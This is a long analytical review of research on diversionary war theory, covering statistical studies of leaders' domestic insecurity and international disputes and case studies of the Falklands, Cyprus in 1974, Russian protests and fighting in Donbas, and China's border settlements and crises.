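The trap is also a poor example of diversion, because a president who has just won a four-year term is about as secure as an elected leader can be. If new presidents have more dangerous disputes, uncertainty about their resolve is a better explanation than fear of losing office.

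New leaders may also avoid conflict while they establish themselves at home. *Leadership Turnover, Domestic Constraints, and International Conflict* (2026) uses evidence from ancient China and proposes that successors face domestic constraints when they first take power, however strong they are in absolute terms. Ancient Chinese rulers faced no elections or opinion polls, so any such constraints must have had other sources, perhaps ministers, generals or relatives.

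### When rivals avoid a troubled leader

Strategic conflict avoidance could mask diversion in all of these studies. If trouble at home makes a leader twice as likely to escalate a quarrel, but rivals avoid half of their usual quarrels with that leader, the number of disputes will not change.

The idea can be tested because it also predicts how rivals will behave. In a 1997 article, Brett Ashley Leeds and David Davis studied 18 rich democracies from 1952 to 1988. They found no consistent link between a weak economy or an approaching election and the government's aggression. But other states were less likely to challenge a government when domestic conditions gave its leader a reason to welcome a conflict.

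Two later studies of the United States found evidence of avoidance. In 2003 David Clark used a statistical model in which foreign states partly controlled how many opportunities a president had to use force. In 2005 Fordham found that America's rivals became less confrontational when economic conditions gave the president more reason to divert.

Insecure leaders across the world have also been less likely than secure ones to become targets in international crises. Avoidance would produce this pattern, which is evidence against Blainey's claim that trouble at home tends to invite attack. But rivals might have other reasons for holding back. The World's *The leftovers* (2021) describes an argument by the political scientist Robert Schub that the prospect of a change of leader can make peace more likely. Schub points out that peace has costs, such as the money a state must keep spending on its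 army to deter an enemy. If a hostile foreign leader seems likely to lose office soon, paying that cost for another year may look better than fighting.

Other evidence points towards Blainey. Gelpi and Joseph Grieco argued in 2001 that inexperienced leaders make more attractive targets, perhaps because challengers expect them to concede. This does not directly contradict the evidence for avoidance, since a new leader is not necessarily insecure, but it shows that not every kind of weakness makes rivals cautious.

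Rivals can avoid a leader who is in trouble only if they know about the trouble. Anyone can look up an American president's poll ratings and the date of the next election, but coup plotters try to keep their plans secret. This suggests another explanation for Chiozza and Goemans's 2011 finding. Perhaps leaders at risk of regular removal want conflict too, but rivals can see that they are in trouble and stay away, while leaders who fear a coup still find opponents who do not know about the threat. To rule this out, researchers would have to examine how rivals treat each kind of leader.

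Rivals' avoidance of insecure leaders can't explain every failure to find evidence of diversionary conflict. A leader determined to have a conflict can invent a pretext, or attack without one. Rivals' caution would also have to be very strong to explain why insecure leaders started only a third as many crises as secure ones. If insecurity doubled leaders' willingness to fight, rivals would have to remove five sixths of insecure leaders' opportunities to produce that result.

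### Old rivals and unsettled claims

An existing quarrel is the hardest kind to avoid. Two states that claim the same province cannot easily make the issue disappear whenever one of their leaders is in trouble, and their publics already see each other as enemies.

Sara Mitchell and Brandon Prins argued in 2004 that rivalry gives leaders the opportunity for diversion. They used high inflation as their measure of domestic trouble and found that it was linked to starting militarized disputes mainly between long-standing rivals. This could help explain why studies covering every pair of states so often find no link between domestic trouble and conflict, since most pairs, such as Bolivia and Finland, have nothing to fight about even when their leaders are in trouble at home.

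*Contentious Issues as Opportunities for Diversionary Behavior* uses data on competing claims to territory, maritime areas and cross-border rivers. States with such claims were more likely to start militarized disputes in general. Among these states, disputes were more likely when inflation was high and when the claim was especially important or had already led to the use of force. This fits the idea that the best option for a leader with diversionary motives is to escalate a dispute over an existing claim.

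Inflation is an awkward measure, however, because preparing for conflict can cause it. A government that expects to fight a rival may print money to buy weapons, so prices rise before the dispute begins. The timing would look like diversion even if the leader's only concern was the rival's army. Using the previous year's inflation does not solve this, since governments often prepare well in advance.

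The opponent's strength also seems to matter. Crisher and Souva (2016), in *Diversion for All*, found that between 1946 and 2000 domestic problems made weak states more likely to attack strong ones, but had little effect on whether strong states attacked weak ones. This is surprising if we expect troubled leaders to look for easy victories. It fits Haynes's prediction about leaders who need to prove their competence, and gambling for resurrection might produce the same pattern.

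The result does not show which motive is responsible. A weak state with problems at home may attack a strong neighbour because its leader is desperate, or because its government fears that the neighbour is about to exploit its weakness. Only the first is gambling for resurrection. If the finding is correct, though, it suggests that domestic trouble predicts how smaller states act towards stronger ones better than it predicts how great powers act towards weaker ones.

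### How much depends on the measure

Studies using different data disagree even on whether conflict helps leaders. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues studied 588 leaders from 35 states in Europe and North America between 1920 and 1992, and reported in 2001 that those who took part in international disputes improved their chances of staying in office. Chiozza and Goemans studied almost the same years but included the rest of the world, and found that a higher risk of starting a crisis made leaders more likely to lose office.

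The two studies also covered different groups of leaders. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues looked at leaders who had entered a dispute, many of whom presumably did so because they expected to benefit. Chiozza and Goemans's estimate covers leaders in dangerous positions, whether or not they went on to start a dispute. The success of leaders who chose to take the risk is a poor guide to how other leaders would fare if they took it.

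The crises in Chiozza and Goemans's data are usually more serious than militarized disputes. A leader might use minor disputes to impress voters while avoiding crises that could get out of control, so results for one may not hold for the other. Neither reliably predicts full-scale war.

The general claim that insecure leaders start more conflicts fails when researchers measure insecurity by overall unrest, the predicted risk of losing office or the election calendar. There is better evidence that established autocrats start more disputes than new ones, since the data cover 175 years and the result does not depend on lasting differences between countries.

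The link between inflation and disputes over existing quarrels appears in data on rivalries and in data on territorial and maritime claims. This makes it more credible than a result from a single dataset, but the evidence would be stronger if unrest or falling growth produced the same pattern. The effect of forcible removal has the clearest theory behind it and also explains why the earlier results were negative. But researchers can't observe a leader's fear of a coup, so the result depends on how well they can estimate that fear from coups that happened.

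All these effects also start from a low base. In the 2003 estimates, even the most dangerous group, secure leaders of regimes in turmoil, had about a 5 per cent chance of starting a crisis in a given year. If fear of a coup doubled an autocrat's risk from 1.4 to 2.8 per cent, the autocrat would still have about a 97 per cent chance of not starting one that year.

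## Single conflicts examined closely

Statistics can show that a certain kind of leader fights more often, but not why a particular leader chose to fight. A close study of one conflict can establish when a government began to plan, what it expected the enemy to do, and whether its troubles at home came before the plan. But the case may be unusual, and researchers often pick conflicts that already look like diversion.

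### Argentina's decision to seize the Falklands

The Falkland Islands lie several hundred miles off the Argentine coast. Britain has governed them since 1833, and Argentina, which calls them the Malvinas, has claimed them ever since. According to *Logics of War* (Weisiger, 2013), British governments saw little value in the islands but would not hand them over against the islanders' wishes, so they let the negotiations drag on without a settlement.

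The military junta that took power in Argentina in 1976 promised order and economic growth. As many as 30,000 people "disappeared" in its campaign against the left, while inflation stayed high, unemployment rose and wages stagnated. By 1981 the armed forces were becoming divided, and in December hardliners ousted the president and installed an army general, Leopoldo Galtieri. Unions were growing more willing to protest, and the main political parties were jointly demanding civilian rule. Several sources report that Galtieri hoped to win an election himself after the junta handed over power.

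The new junta needed a success and had little prospect of one at home. It also expected the pope's mediation in a territorial dispute with Chile to end badly, so it made the Falklands its main goal for 1982. On 5 January it ordered the armed forces to plan a bloodless invasion. At the same time it demanded talks that would transfer sovereignty by the end of the year. If Britain refused, the junta would invade in the second half of the year.

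An unplanned quarrel over South Georgia, a remote island that both countries also claimed, brought the invasion forward. After a debate in the British Parliament on 23 March, the junta feared that Britain would reinforce the Falklands and make a bloodless landing impossible. On 26 March it decided to invade. The force sailed two days later and took the islands on 2 April without British casualties.

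The junta did not expect a war. Galtieri said in an interview near the end of the fighting that he had judged a British response "scarcely possible and totally improbable". His government's behaviour in April is better evidence, because he could not revise it afterwards. The armed forces had no plans beyond the landing, and they began sending soldiers home almost as soon as they had taken the islands.

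The junta was wrong to think Britain wouldn't fight, but its reasons were sensible. Britain kept fewer than 50 marines on the Falklands, and in June 1981 it had decided to withdraw the *Endurance*, its only armed ship in the area. Two years before the invasion, Thatcher's government had been willing to negotiate about sovereignty without telling the islanders. Even the Soviet government apparently doubted that Britain would fight. Because the junta thought its odds were good, the initial invasion is a poor example of gambling for resurrection.

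### How much the unrest explains

In the simplest diversionary account, the junta invaded to get protesters off the streets. E-International Relations' *The Falklands War*, citing a 1992 study by Jack Levy and Lily Vakili, attributes the change of date to growing economic and social unrest, including a call for labour demonstrations on 30 March. Weisiger objects that the junta gave the order four days before those demonstrations began. This objection is not quite decisive, because unions announce demonstrations in advance and the junta may already have been worried about this one. But planning had been under way since January, and fear of British reinforcements is enough to explain the hurry in March.

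The junta's troubles better explain why it wanted a settlement in 1982. Earlier Argentine governments had the same claim and could have taken the same risks, but they preferred quiet talks that would not alienate the islanders. The junta also had no military reason to act that year. Britain was reducing its presence in the South Atlantic, so an invasion would probably have become easier with time, and a government that felt safe at home could have waited.

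Schenoni, Braniff and Battaglino (2019) reject this reading in *Was the Malvinas/Falklands a Diversionary War?*. They use the records of the Rattenbach Commission, which Argentina declassified in 2012. The commission was an official inquiry that took evidence in secret and under oath within a year of the war. All three members of the junta testified, and the chairman asked officials directly about diversion and miscalculation. The paper concludes that the testimony counts against both explanations.

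They instead attribute the invasion to Argentina's long decline as a regional power. They draw on prospect theory, which says that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and take greater risks to avoid losses. For example, someone who would rather have a certain $50 than toss a coin for $100 may still toss a coin to avoid a certain loss of $50, even though they could lose $100. Argentines had never accepted the loss of the islands, so their leaders saw an invasion as recovering a loss rather than making a gain. The small group that made the decision also had little contact with the diplomats and intelligence analysts who might have dissuaded them.

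The testimony is valuable, but the witnesses had just lost a war and had every reason to deny that they had started it to become popular. Decline also develops slowly, so it doesn't explain well why a decision was made in a particular year. Schenoni and his co-authors have a better argument, which is that the invasion was one of a series of aggressive moves by the junta. In 1978, when its hold on power was firmer, the junta nearly attacked Chile over islands in the Beagle Channel. But it pulled back, whereas the weaker junta of 1982 invaded.

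Weisiger concludes that the junta would not have invaded if it had been secure at home, or if it had known how large the risk was. This is a modest version of diversionary theory, in which unrest made the junta more willing to act on an old claim. Fravel, however, finds little support for the theory in this case.

### Cyprus in 1974

Turkey's invasion of Cyprus, the other case Fravel examined, also looks at first like diversion. Bülent Ecevit had been prime minister for about six months and led an awkward coalition of secular and Islamist parties. The quarrel involved Greece, an old enemy, and a Turkish minority whose safety mattered a great deal to the Turkish public.

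But a coup in Cyprus determined when Turkey acted. On 15 July 1974, forces backed by the military government in Athens overthrew the president of Cyprus, Archbishop Makarios, and replaced him with a supporter of union with Greece. Turkey landed troops five days later, citing the 1960 treaty under which it, Britain and Greece had guaranteed the island's independence. Turkish governments had already threatened to intervene in 1964 and 1967. A more secure prime minister would probably have done much the same.

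Turkey's second offensive, in August, is harder to explain by the coup, since the coup government had already fallen. Turkish troops then held only a small part of the island, and peace talks had just failed, so there was a military case for advancing. The war's popularity may also have made it easier to continue. That popularity did not keep Ecevit in office. He resigned in September, hoping to turn it into a majority at an early election, but the other parties would not agree to one. By the following spring a rival was prime minister.

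The Greek government is arguably a better example of a government gambling abroad. The officers who ran it had faced a student uprising the previous November, and union with Cyprus would have been a national triumph. Instead, the dictatorship collapsed within days of the Turkish landing. A dataset that recorded only which state invaded would list Turkey as the attacker and omit the insecure Greek government, whose coup in Cyprus began the crisis.

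Fravel argues that the weak results in two such favourable cases raise doubts about the theory more widely. They also weaken one explanation of why democratising states would be especially likely to use force, which is that their leaders need a diversion. Two cases cannot rule out diversion elsewhere, but they show how easily a domestic crisis and a foreign one can coincide, and how different the decision can look once the order of events is clear.

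### Why diversionary wars tend to be short

The Falklands landing rallied the public behind the junta, and protests turned into celebrations overnight. But the public's enthusiasm then made it impossible for the junta to retreat. Alexander Haig, the American secretary of state, and other mediators tried to negotiate a settlement while a British task force sailed south. The junta offered concessions to save British pride but insisted on eventual Argentine sovereignty, while Britain demanded that Argentina withdraw first.

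At this stage the junta was gambling for resurrection. Giving up the islands would have ended its rule, so even a small chance of holding them was better than a settlement. The junta still refused to concede sovereignty as British troops advanced. By then a concession would have achieved little, because Britain would no longer offer anything in return.

The Argentine garrison surrendered on 14 June, but Galtieri wanted to fight on. He had compared losing the islands to the evacuation from Dunkirk in 1940, which had not ended Britain's war. For several days his government refused to recognise a ceasefire. It could have tried to make the islands too hard for Britain to hold, and officials in Washington worried that Argentina would keep attacking them from the air. But when Galtieri called a rally in Buenos Aires, the crowd accused the commanders of betraying the soldiers, and the junta used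 force to disperse it. The armed services began blaming one another. Officers who had played no part in the war soon replaced the junta, and Argentina elected a civilian president the following year.

Weisiger uses this episode to support a general argument about how long wars last. A leader who fights for private reasons has to persuade citizens that the war is in their interest. This can work at first because they know less about the war than the leader does, but casualties and defeats gradually reveal the truth. Eventually people ignore the leader's orders or replace the leader. Heavy fighting speeds this up, so such a war can be long or intense but should not be both.

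Most war deaths occur in wars that are both long and intense. The table gives Weisiger's figures for wars between states over the past two centuries. A long war is one that lasts more than a year, and intensity is the rate at which people die.

| Type of war | Share of wars | Share of battle deaths | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, low intensity | 43% | 2% | Falklands War |
| Short, high intensity | 29% | 3% | Persian Gulf War |
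| Long, low intensity | 18% | 9% | Vietnam War |
| Long, high intensity | 10% | 86% | The two world wars |

Weisiger attributes the most destructive wars mainly to commitment problems, including the fear of decline that motivates preventive wars. A state that fights because it cannot trust a rising enemy has no reason to stop until it has removed the threat, which may require total victory. On this account, preventive wars are more likely than diversionary ones to last for years.

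Leaders with private aims can fight for longer if the public pays little attention. Between 1919 and 1921, France fought Turkish nationalists for Cilicia, a region north of Syria that mattered little to most French people. Weisiger blames the war on a colonial faction of probably fewer than 5,000 people, which had great influence among civil servants and played down the resistance French troops were meeting. France withdrew after about two years. A leader seeking a diversion cannot use this method, because the public has to notice a war to be distracted by it.

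The Falklands War only partly supports Weisiger's theory, since any government might have stopped fighting after losing the islands. His best evidence comes from after the surrender, when the junta wanted to continue and its own public and officers prevented it. The argument should also apply less well where a government can hide defeats for a long time.

### Gambling in a war already under way

Germany's conduct in the First World War seems to contradict this account, because its leaders kept gambling in a war that was long and extremely intense. The submarine campaign that Goemans and Fey studied brought the United States into the war without forcing Britain to negotiate. In March 1918 General Ludendorff gambled again, with an offensive in France meant to win the war before American troops arrived in large numbers. Germany gained a good deal of ground but lost hundreds of thousands of men,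 and by August its army was retreating.

The two cases differ in how the wars began. Argentina's junta started its war and then had to justify the cost. In 1917 most Germans already believed that they were fighting to defend their country, so the government did not need to create support for the war, only to keep people from learning how poor the odds had become. Censorship helped, and so did the position of German troops, who were still deep inside France and Belgium.

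This support collapsed quickly once the truth came out. At the end of September 1918 Ludendorff told the government that it must seek an armistice. A month later, sailors refused to put to sea for a last battle with the British fleet, and their mutiny spread into a revolution. The Kaiser abdicated on 9 November. Weisiger describes a similar process, but this one took years instead of weeks. A leader's private motives may therefore do less damage by starting a new war than by prolonging one that began for other reasons.

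### Other ways to deal with unrest

Oakes (2006), in *Diversionary War and Argentina's Invasion of the Falkland Islands*, noted that researchers usually look for a direct link between unrest and the use of force. This leaves out the other things a government in trouble can try. If one government answers a wave of strikes by raising wages and another by invading a neighbour, a study of unrest and war will find a weak link, although unrest caused the second government's war.

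Oakes (2012), in *Diversionary War*, treats diversion as one of several options open to a government facing unrest. The others include repression, economic reform and foreign intervention, according to a review of the book in Strategic Studies Quarterly. A government with money can meet some of the protesters' demands, and one with a reliable police force can arrest their leaders. Oakes expects rich and poor states to be equally likely to stage diversionary spectacles (displays of force short of war), but poor states to be more likely to fight diversionary wars.

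Argentina's government had few good options left in 1982. It had no money to buy off the unions. It could still repress them, but its earlier killings were now one of the main complaints against it. Real political concessions would have meant giving up power. Oakes also examines a richer and more democratic state, the United States, where President James Buchanan decided to send troops to Mormon Utah in 1857, when the quarrel over slavery was dividing the country.

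Oakes finds that diversionary wars between states do little to reduce unrest, that diversionary conflicts short of war tend to make it worse, and that economic policies are more effective. Part of this difference may come from which governments choose diversion. If they do so only after running out of money and public trust, their troubles would probably have worsened anyway, and comparing them with governments that could afford reforms will make diversion look more harmful than it is.

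Leaders may still choose a policy that usually fails. Unrest that grows over several years hardly matters to someone who expects to lose power within months. If Oakes is right about poor states, other countries can affect the choice. A loan might let an embattled government pay for reforms, while economic sanctions could remove one of its peaceful options.

### Russian protests and fighting in eastern Ukraine

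Most case studies concern a single decision to go to war. But researchers can follow many smaller decisions over several years in Donbas, the part of eastern Ukraine where Russia backed armed separatists from 2014. The conflict killed more than 14,000 people before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. From 2015 neither side gained any ground, but the violence kept rising and falling.

In *Diversionary Escalation*, Ayers, Blair, Ruggiero, Wright and Sonin test whether these changes followed protests inside Russia. Their data come from ceasefire monitors sent by the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. The monitors used patrols, sensors and aerial surveillance, and published daily reports (Harris School of Public Policy, 2026). The researchers used these reports to compile records of about 1.87 million ceasefire violations between April 2015 and February 2022, or roughly 740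 a day. Each record gives the place, target, source of fire and tactic.

They matched these records to detailed information on opposition protests in Russia and found more separatist violence in Ukraine after periods of greater protest. They also analysed the text of Russian television, radio and print coverage from both state-controlled and nominally independent outlets. When protests increased, coverage of Ukraine became more hostile.

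Russia's government was also arresting protesters at the time. Earlier theories, including Gelpi's, assumed that rulers choose between repression and diversion. The Ukrainian evidence suggests that an autocrat can do both at once. Hostile news about a foreign enemy may make repression easier if it persuades people that the protesters are helping that enemy.

#### Why escalation is easier than starting a war

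A government that escalates an existing conflict already has fighters, weapons and supply lines in place. Its public knows the enemy and may care about the territory in dispute. The government can increase shelling without declaring war, and can stop after a week. If the fighters belong to a proxy, an armed group that a state supports but does not officially command, the government can also deny responsibility.

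Each of these makes the decision easier and less dangerous, so a leader does not have to be desperate to make it. In the model in *Diversionary Escalation*, citizens rely on unreliable news to decide whether to rebel. By combining proxy violence with propaganda, the regime changes what they believe and makes it harder for the opposition to coordinate. The Becker Friedman Institute reports that in the model this works for regimes about to fall, and also for those that face substantial opposition but would survive anyway and so have no need to gamble for resurrection.

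A proxy war is less useful for proving a leader's competence. Russia denied that its forces were fighting in Donbas, so Vladimir Putin could not easily claim credit for a success there, and the front line barely moved anyway. The benefit had to come from distracting people, blaming Ukraine, or making people feel that Russia was under threat.

#### Other explanations for the pattern

The large number of ceasefire violations makes the evidence look stronger than it is. With 740 violations a day, a study might detect an increase of 2 per cent, or about 15 a day, but few Russians would notice an increase that small, and it could not distract anyone without news coverage. Large protests were much rarer and came mostly in a few waves, such as those of summer 2019 and early 2021, so a few coincidences could greatly affect the result.

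Protests and fighting may also both have followed the seasons, since warm, dry weather makes both easier. Comparing each month with the same month in other years would reduce this problem. Separatist commanders also had their own reasons to fight and could have increased their fire without instructions from Moscow. The media evidence helps address this possibility, because commanders in Donetsk did not control Russian television. But journalists also cover a conflict more when it gets worse, so the hostile coverage may have been a response to the violence.

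The monitors' records have weaknesses too. *Achievements and Limitations of the OSCE's Special Monitoring Mission to Ukraine*, from the Swedish research centre SCEEUS, describes Russian obstruction and a shortage of resources. The monitors' methods and technology also improved over the years, so a rise in recorded violations might partly reflect better detection, but gradual improvement could not easily produce an increase after each wave of protest. Obstruction is a more serious problem if separatists kept monitors away when planning attacks, although this would hide violence and so make the link with protest look weaker.

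The early months of 2021 show how many explanations can fit one episode. Russia arrested the opposition leader Alexei Navalny on 17 January, and large protests began on 23 January. According to New Eastern Europe (2021), 24 Ukrainian soldiers died in the first three months of the year, compared with four during the five-month ceasefire of 2020. Diversion would predict this kind of increase at a time of domestic unrest.

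But New Eastern Europe suggests that the violence could have been revenge for the Ukrainian government's decision in early February to freeze the assets of Taras Kozak, a member of parliament from the same pro-Russian party as Putin's friend Viktor Medvedchuk. *Rising Tensions in Ukraine Are Not Necessarily a Prelude to Renewed ‘Hot’*, from the British defence institute RUSI, says it is more likely that each side was trying to provoke the other into breaking the ceasefire. The shooting had begun to increase at the start of the year, before both the protests and the asset freeze, so neither can explain the whole rise. The ceasefire may simply have been breaking down.

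Russia also massed troops near Ukraine that spring. Inkstick's *Darling Ukraine, It's Not You, It's Me* interpreted this as a way to rally Russians and draw attention away from Navalny, whose health was failing in prison. The troops did not cross the border, so Putin got whatever publicity the threat produced without going to war.

The study of Donbas is good evidence that protest in Russia and violence in Ukraine were connected, because the pattern covers almost seven years and the protests came first. It is much weaker evidence about the full-scale invasion of February 2022. By then Navalny was in prison, a court had banned his organisations, and no protest movement was large enough to threaten Putin. The invasion also had none of the advantages of a proxy war, since Russia could not deny it or easily stop it.

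That war has since created its own domestic trouble. In July 2026, Crowley warned in *Russia, Ukraine, and the Danger of Escalation* that Putin might escalate because of an approaching economic crisis and a possible threat to his rule. Ukrainian drone attacks had caused long queues for petrol, and polls showed growing dissatisfaction. If he did escalate for these reasons, his position would resemble that of Germany's leaders in 1917 more than his own during the Donbas conflict. He would be trying to escape the consequences of a war he was already fighting, and he could not reduce the violence again without having to explain what the war had achieved.

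## China's record under domestic strain

China offers a longer test than Argentina or Russia, because the same party has governed through several severe domestic crises since 1949. China has also had 23 territorial disputes in that time, so its leaders have usually had one they could escalate. If troubled governments often start conflicts to rally their people, China's record should contain clear examples.

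Many observers expect China to start a conflict to distract from trouble at home. In 2015 Robert Blackwill and Kurt Campbell, two former American officials, warned that Xi Jinping might escalate a territorial dispute to draw attention away from the economy. In 2023 President Joe Biden called China's economy a "ticking time bomb" and suggested that its leaders might "do bad things". Fravel (2023), in *The myth of Chinese diversionary war*, replied that Chinese leaders have rarely, if ever, started a conflict purely as a diversion. That doesn't rule out wars with mixed motives, which would still be diversionary if domestic politics were the main motive. But the Chinese cases, unlike those of the Falklands and Cyprus, also show what a government in trouble did instead of fighting.

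### Famine, revolt and concessions

In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise China and collectivise its farms within a few years. Between 20 and 30 million people starved to death from 1959 to 1962, and the economy shrank by 27 per cent in 1961. Meanwhile a revolt spread across Tibet. At its height, perhaps more than 50,000 rebels controlled most of the region outside two main towns and the highways.

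The government crushed the Tibetan revolt with great brutality while beginning to offer land to its neighbours. Fravel's 2005 article traces this process using party histories and memoirs. China had put off Nepal's request for border talks in 1956, and its talks with Burma had stalled in 1957 because China would not accept Burma's demands. In August 1959 Chinese troops chasing Tibetan rebels clashed with Indian soldiers. Two weeks later the Politburo, the party's leading committee, agreed to seek a negotiated border with India, and in January 1960 party leaders decided to settle quickly with Burma and Nepal too. Burma soon received much of what China had refused it in 1957. Nepal kept most of the disputed pasture and mountain passes, and allowed Chinese troops to carry out limited operations against Tibetan rebels on its territory.

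Fravel calls this a "diversionary peace". A neighbour with a border dispute has a reason to shelter rebels or let them buy weapons. A government that fears losing a province can therefore gain by giving up a little disputed land in return for the neighbour's help in keeping the province. Peaceful borders also free soldiers and money for use at home.

The same thing happened in 1962, when China was still recovering from the famine. More than 60,000 Kazakhs fled from Xinjiang, in the north-west, to the Soviet Union, across a border that China guarded with 110 soldiers. China then pressed for talks with Mongolia, Pakistan and North Korea, all of which it had turned away before. The table shows how much disputed land China received in some of the settlements that followed domestic trouble.

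| Trouble at home | Neighbour | Main agreements | China's share of the disputed land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revolt in Tibet | Burma | 1960 | 18% |
| Revolt in Tibet | Nepal | 1960–61 | 6% |
| Famine, unrest in Xinjiang | Mongolia | 1962 | 29% |
| Famine, unrest in Xinjiang | Pakistan | 1963 | 60% |
| Famine, unrest in Xinjiang | Afghanistan | 1963 | None |
| Tiananmen protests | Soviet Union (eastern border) | 1991 | 52% of river islands |
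| Tiananmen protests | Laos | 1991 | 50% |
| Violence in Xinjiang | Kazakhstan | 1994–98 | 22% |
| Violence in Xinjiang | Kyrgyzstan | 1996–98 | 32% |

China might instead have made these concessions to win over its neighbours as its alliance with the Soviet Union broke down. Fravel finds this persuasive for 1962 but thinks domestic insecurity explains more. China made its first offers before the Soviet Union withdrew its advisers in July 1960, and by 1964 it was negotiating seriously with the Soviet Union itself. It also made almost no new offers between the mid-1960s and the late 1980s, even though its rivalry with the Soviet Union was at its worst for much of that time.

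The pattern of compromise was mostly confined to land borders, a limit that matters more today than it did in 1960. China offered to compromise in all 16 disputes along its land frontier, but in only one of four over offshore islands, and never over Taiwan, Hong Kong or Macao. It had never offered a compromise in four of the six disputes still open in 2005: Taiwan, the Paracel and Spratly islands in the South China Sea, and the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China calls the Diaoyu. These four are also the most likely to bring China into conflict with the United States. China's past concessions of remote pasture in return for help against rebels are a poor guide to what a Chinese leader would do about Taiwan.

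One use of force from this period did have a domestic purpose. In August 1958 China began shelling Taiwan-held islands just off the mainland coast. The political scientist Thomas Christensen has argued that Mao wanted the tension to mobilise the population for the Great Leap Forward. Fravel accepted in 2005 that this was perhaps a clear case of radical politics at home leading to belligerence abroad, but his 2023 article leaves it out. But Mao was not insecure in 1958. The famine had not begun, and he wanted people to work harder for a programme he believed in. The shelling therefore supports the idea that leaders use foreign threats for domestic purposes, but not that weak leaders do so most often.

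### Why China attacked India in 1962

China went to war with India in 1962, while it was making peace with its other neighbours. In April 1960 the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, had offered to accept India's position in the eastern part of their border if India accepted China's hold on Aksai Chin, a high plateau in the west. The talks failed, and in early 1962 India began setting up military posts in areas that both countries claimed. After a clash in July, India turned down several Chinese proposals for unconditional talks, and China attacked in October.

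Fravel argues that Mao fought India to destroy its new posts and correct the impression that China was weak, although a popular war fought by a government that had just presided over a famine looks like diversion. A senior Chinese general said at the time that India had moved forward because it saw China as "weak and easily bullied". The war's ending also supports Fravel's argument, since China declared a ceasefire after a month of fighting and, having made its point to India, withdrew from most of the land it had taken in the east.

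Chinese leaders expected neighbours to take advantage of their country's troubles, the pattern Blainey described. They had a phrase for it, *neiyou waihuan*, or "internal troubles, external aggression", which refers to the nineteenth century, when foreign powers seized territory from a declining empire. They had also seen a recent example in March and April 1962, when Chiang Kai-shek, the leader of Taiwan, mobilised his forces for an assault on the mainland while it was in disarray.

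A secure Chinese government might well have attacked too. Fravel (2008), in *Power Shifts and Escalation*, found that China had used force in only six of its 23 territorial disputes, usually when an opponent was strengthening its position in the disputed area. He measures a state's position by how much of the land it holds and how much military force it can use there. India's new posts threatened to change both. If a secure government would also have attacked, the posts were the main cause of the war, and famine and revolt made the Chinese leadership quicker to see them as an attempt to exploit its weakness.

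Sullivan (2014), in a thesis for the United States Air Force, compared China's decisions to fight in 1962, 1969, 1974, 1979 and 1988 and found the same two elements, fear of exploitation after domestic unrest and a perceived decline in China's bargaining power. But comparing wars alone cannot establish how much each element contributed, which also requires looking at the years when China was in turmoil and did not fight.

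### The ambush of 1969

In March 1969 Chinese soldiers ambushed a Soviet patrol on Zhenbao, an island in the Ussuri River. The two states, both nuclear-armed, fought there again that month. The island had no military value. CNA, an American defence research organisation, describes it as uninhabited, often under water, and useful at best for logging and drying fishing nets.

China was then in the third year of the Cultural Revolution, Mao's campaign against supposed enemies within the party, which had brought much of the government to a halt. The historian Li Danhui argues that Mao approved the ambush to unite the party before its Ninth Congress in April, where he meant to end the campaign's most radical phase. Fravel calls this perhaps the only crisis in modern Chinese history that could count as diversionary, but he doubts that it was, because a Mao who wanted a foreign enemy to restore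 unity would have acted in 1967, when he had to send the army to suppress unrest in many provinces. The Soviet Union had also become more threatening. It had doubled its troops on the border, and in 1968 it had invaded Czechoslovakia and claimed a right to intervene in other socialist states.

The argument about timing is weaker than it looks, because Mao had started the turmoil himself and in 1967 was not yet trying to end it. Fravel makes the same point in his 2005 article to explain why the Cultural Revolution led to no territorial concessions. He argues that senior leaders had created the chaos on purpose, so at first it did not threaten them. By that reasoning, a desire for unity would have led Mao to act in early 1969, as he did. The growth in Soviet forces still gave him sufficient reason to want to show resolve, and we have no record of his deliberations that would show which motive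 mattered more.

### After Tiananmen, and after the crash of 2015

The protests of 1989 threatened the party's rule more directly than anything since the Cultural Revolution. They coincided with a sharp economic slowdown and the collapse of communist governments across eastern Europe. Deng Xiaoping, China's most powerful leader, sent the army against the protesters. He then told his colleagues to stay calm and avoid trouble abroad, because Western sanctions threatened the foreign money and technology that his economic reforms depended on.

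Over the next three years China restored normal relations with Indonesia, Singapore, South Korea and Vietnam, and reached a border agreement with the Soviet Union. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev had made the main concession in 1986, so the Chinese government's weakness did not start that process. But before 1989 China had insisted on settling the whole border at once, and afterwards it agreed to settle the eastern and western parts separately.

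China's reaction in 1989 fits the alternatives to diversionary war that Oakes described. The Communist Party could still repress its opponents and had an economic plan it believed in, so it needed peaceful borders more than a foreign enemy.

The stock market crash of 2015 is a weaker test because it did not threaten the party's rule as the protests of 1989 had. The Shanghai index fell by almost 45 per cent between June 2015 and February 2016, and Fravel notes that the government concentrated on steadying the markets and did not start a violent crisis. But only about 9 per cent of Chinese households had money in the Shanghai exchange in 2011, so most people had no direct losses for a leader to distract them from.

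### The islands dispute of 2012

In September 2012 the Japanese government bought three of the disputed Senkaku Islands from their private owner. It hoped to prevent Tokyo's nationalist governor from acquiring them, but China compared the purchase to "an atomic bomb dropped on China". China began regular patrols in the waters around the islands, allowed anti-Japanese protests in many cities and froze high-level contacts with Japan for several years.

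The party was preparing for its Eighteenth Congress that November, where it would hand power to a new generation of leaders. The year had already been difficult because of the fall of Bo Xilai, a prominent regional leader whose wife had murdered a British businessman. A confrontation with Japan offered a convenient distraction, but Japan had moved first, and Fravel argues that Chinese leaders believed it was exploiting their awkward transition. The patrols also continued long after Xi had taken over and secured his position, when a government that had only wanted to get through the congress would have had little reason to keep them up.

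### Threats when share prices fall

Most of these episodes concern the use of force. But a leader who wants to impress people at home may need only a public quarrel, and the best evidence for diversion in China comes from such quarrels.

Brookings' *Diversionary aggression in Chinese foreign policy* describes a study of more than 3,000 interactions between China and the United States from 1990 to 2010. The study assumes that a Chinese leader has more to fear from other senior officials than from the public. In the 1990s the party rewarded loyal officials with posts in state companies that were about to sell shares, which let them buy in cheaply. A fall in the Shanghai exchange therefore hurts the people who could remove the leader, but has little to do with unemployment or inflation. When the exchange fell by 5 to 15 per cent, China was twice as likely to start a dispute with the United States.

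The leader reasons that officials will hesitate to remove someone the public supports, and that a quarrel with a foreign power increases that support. Two other findings fit this reasoning. After falls in the exchange, the party's main newspaper wrote much more favourably about relations between the party and the people. In the month after a diversionary dispute, China conducted about four times as much diplomacy with the United States, nearly all of it in private, as if to limit the damage.

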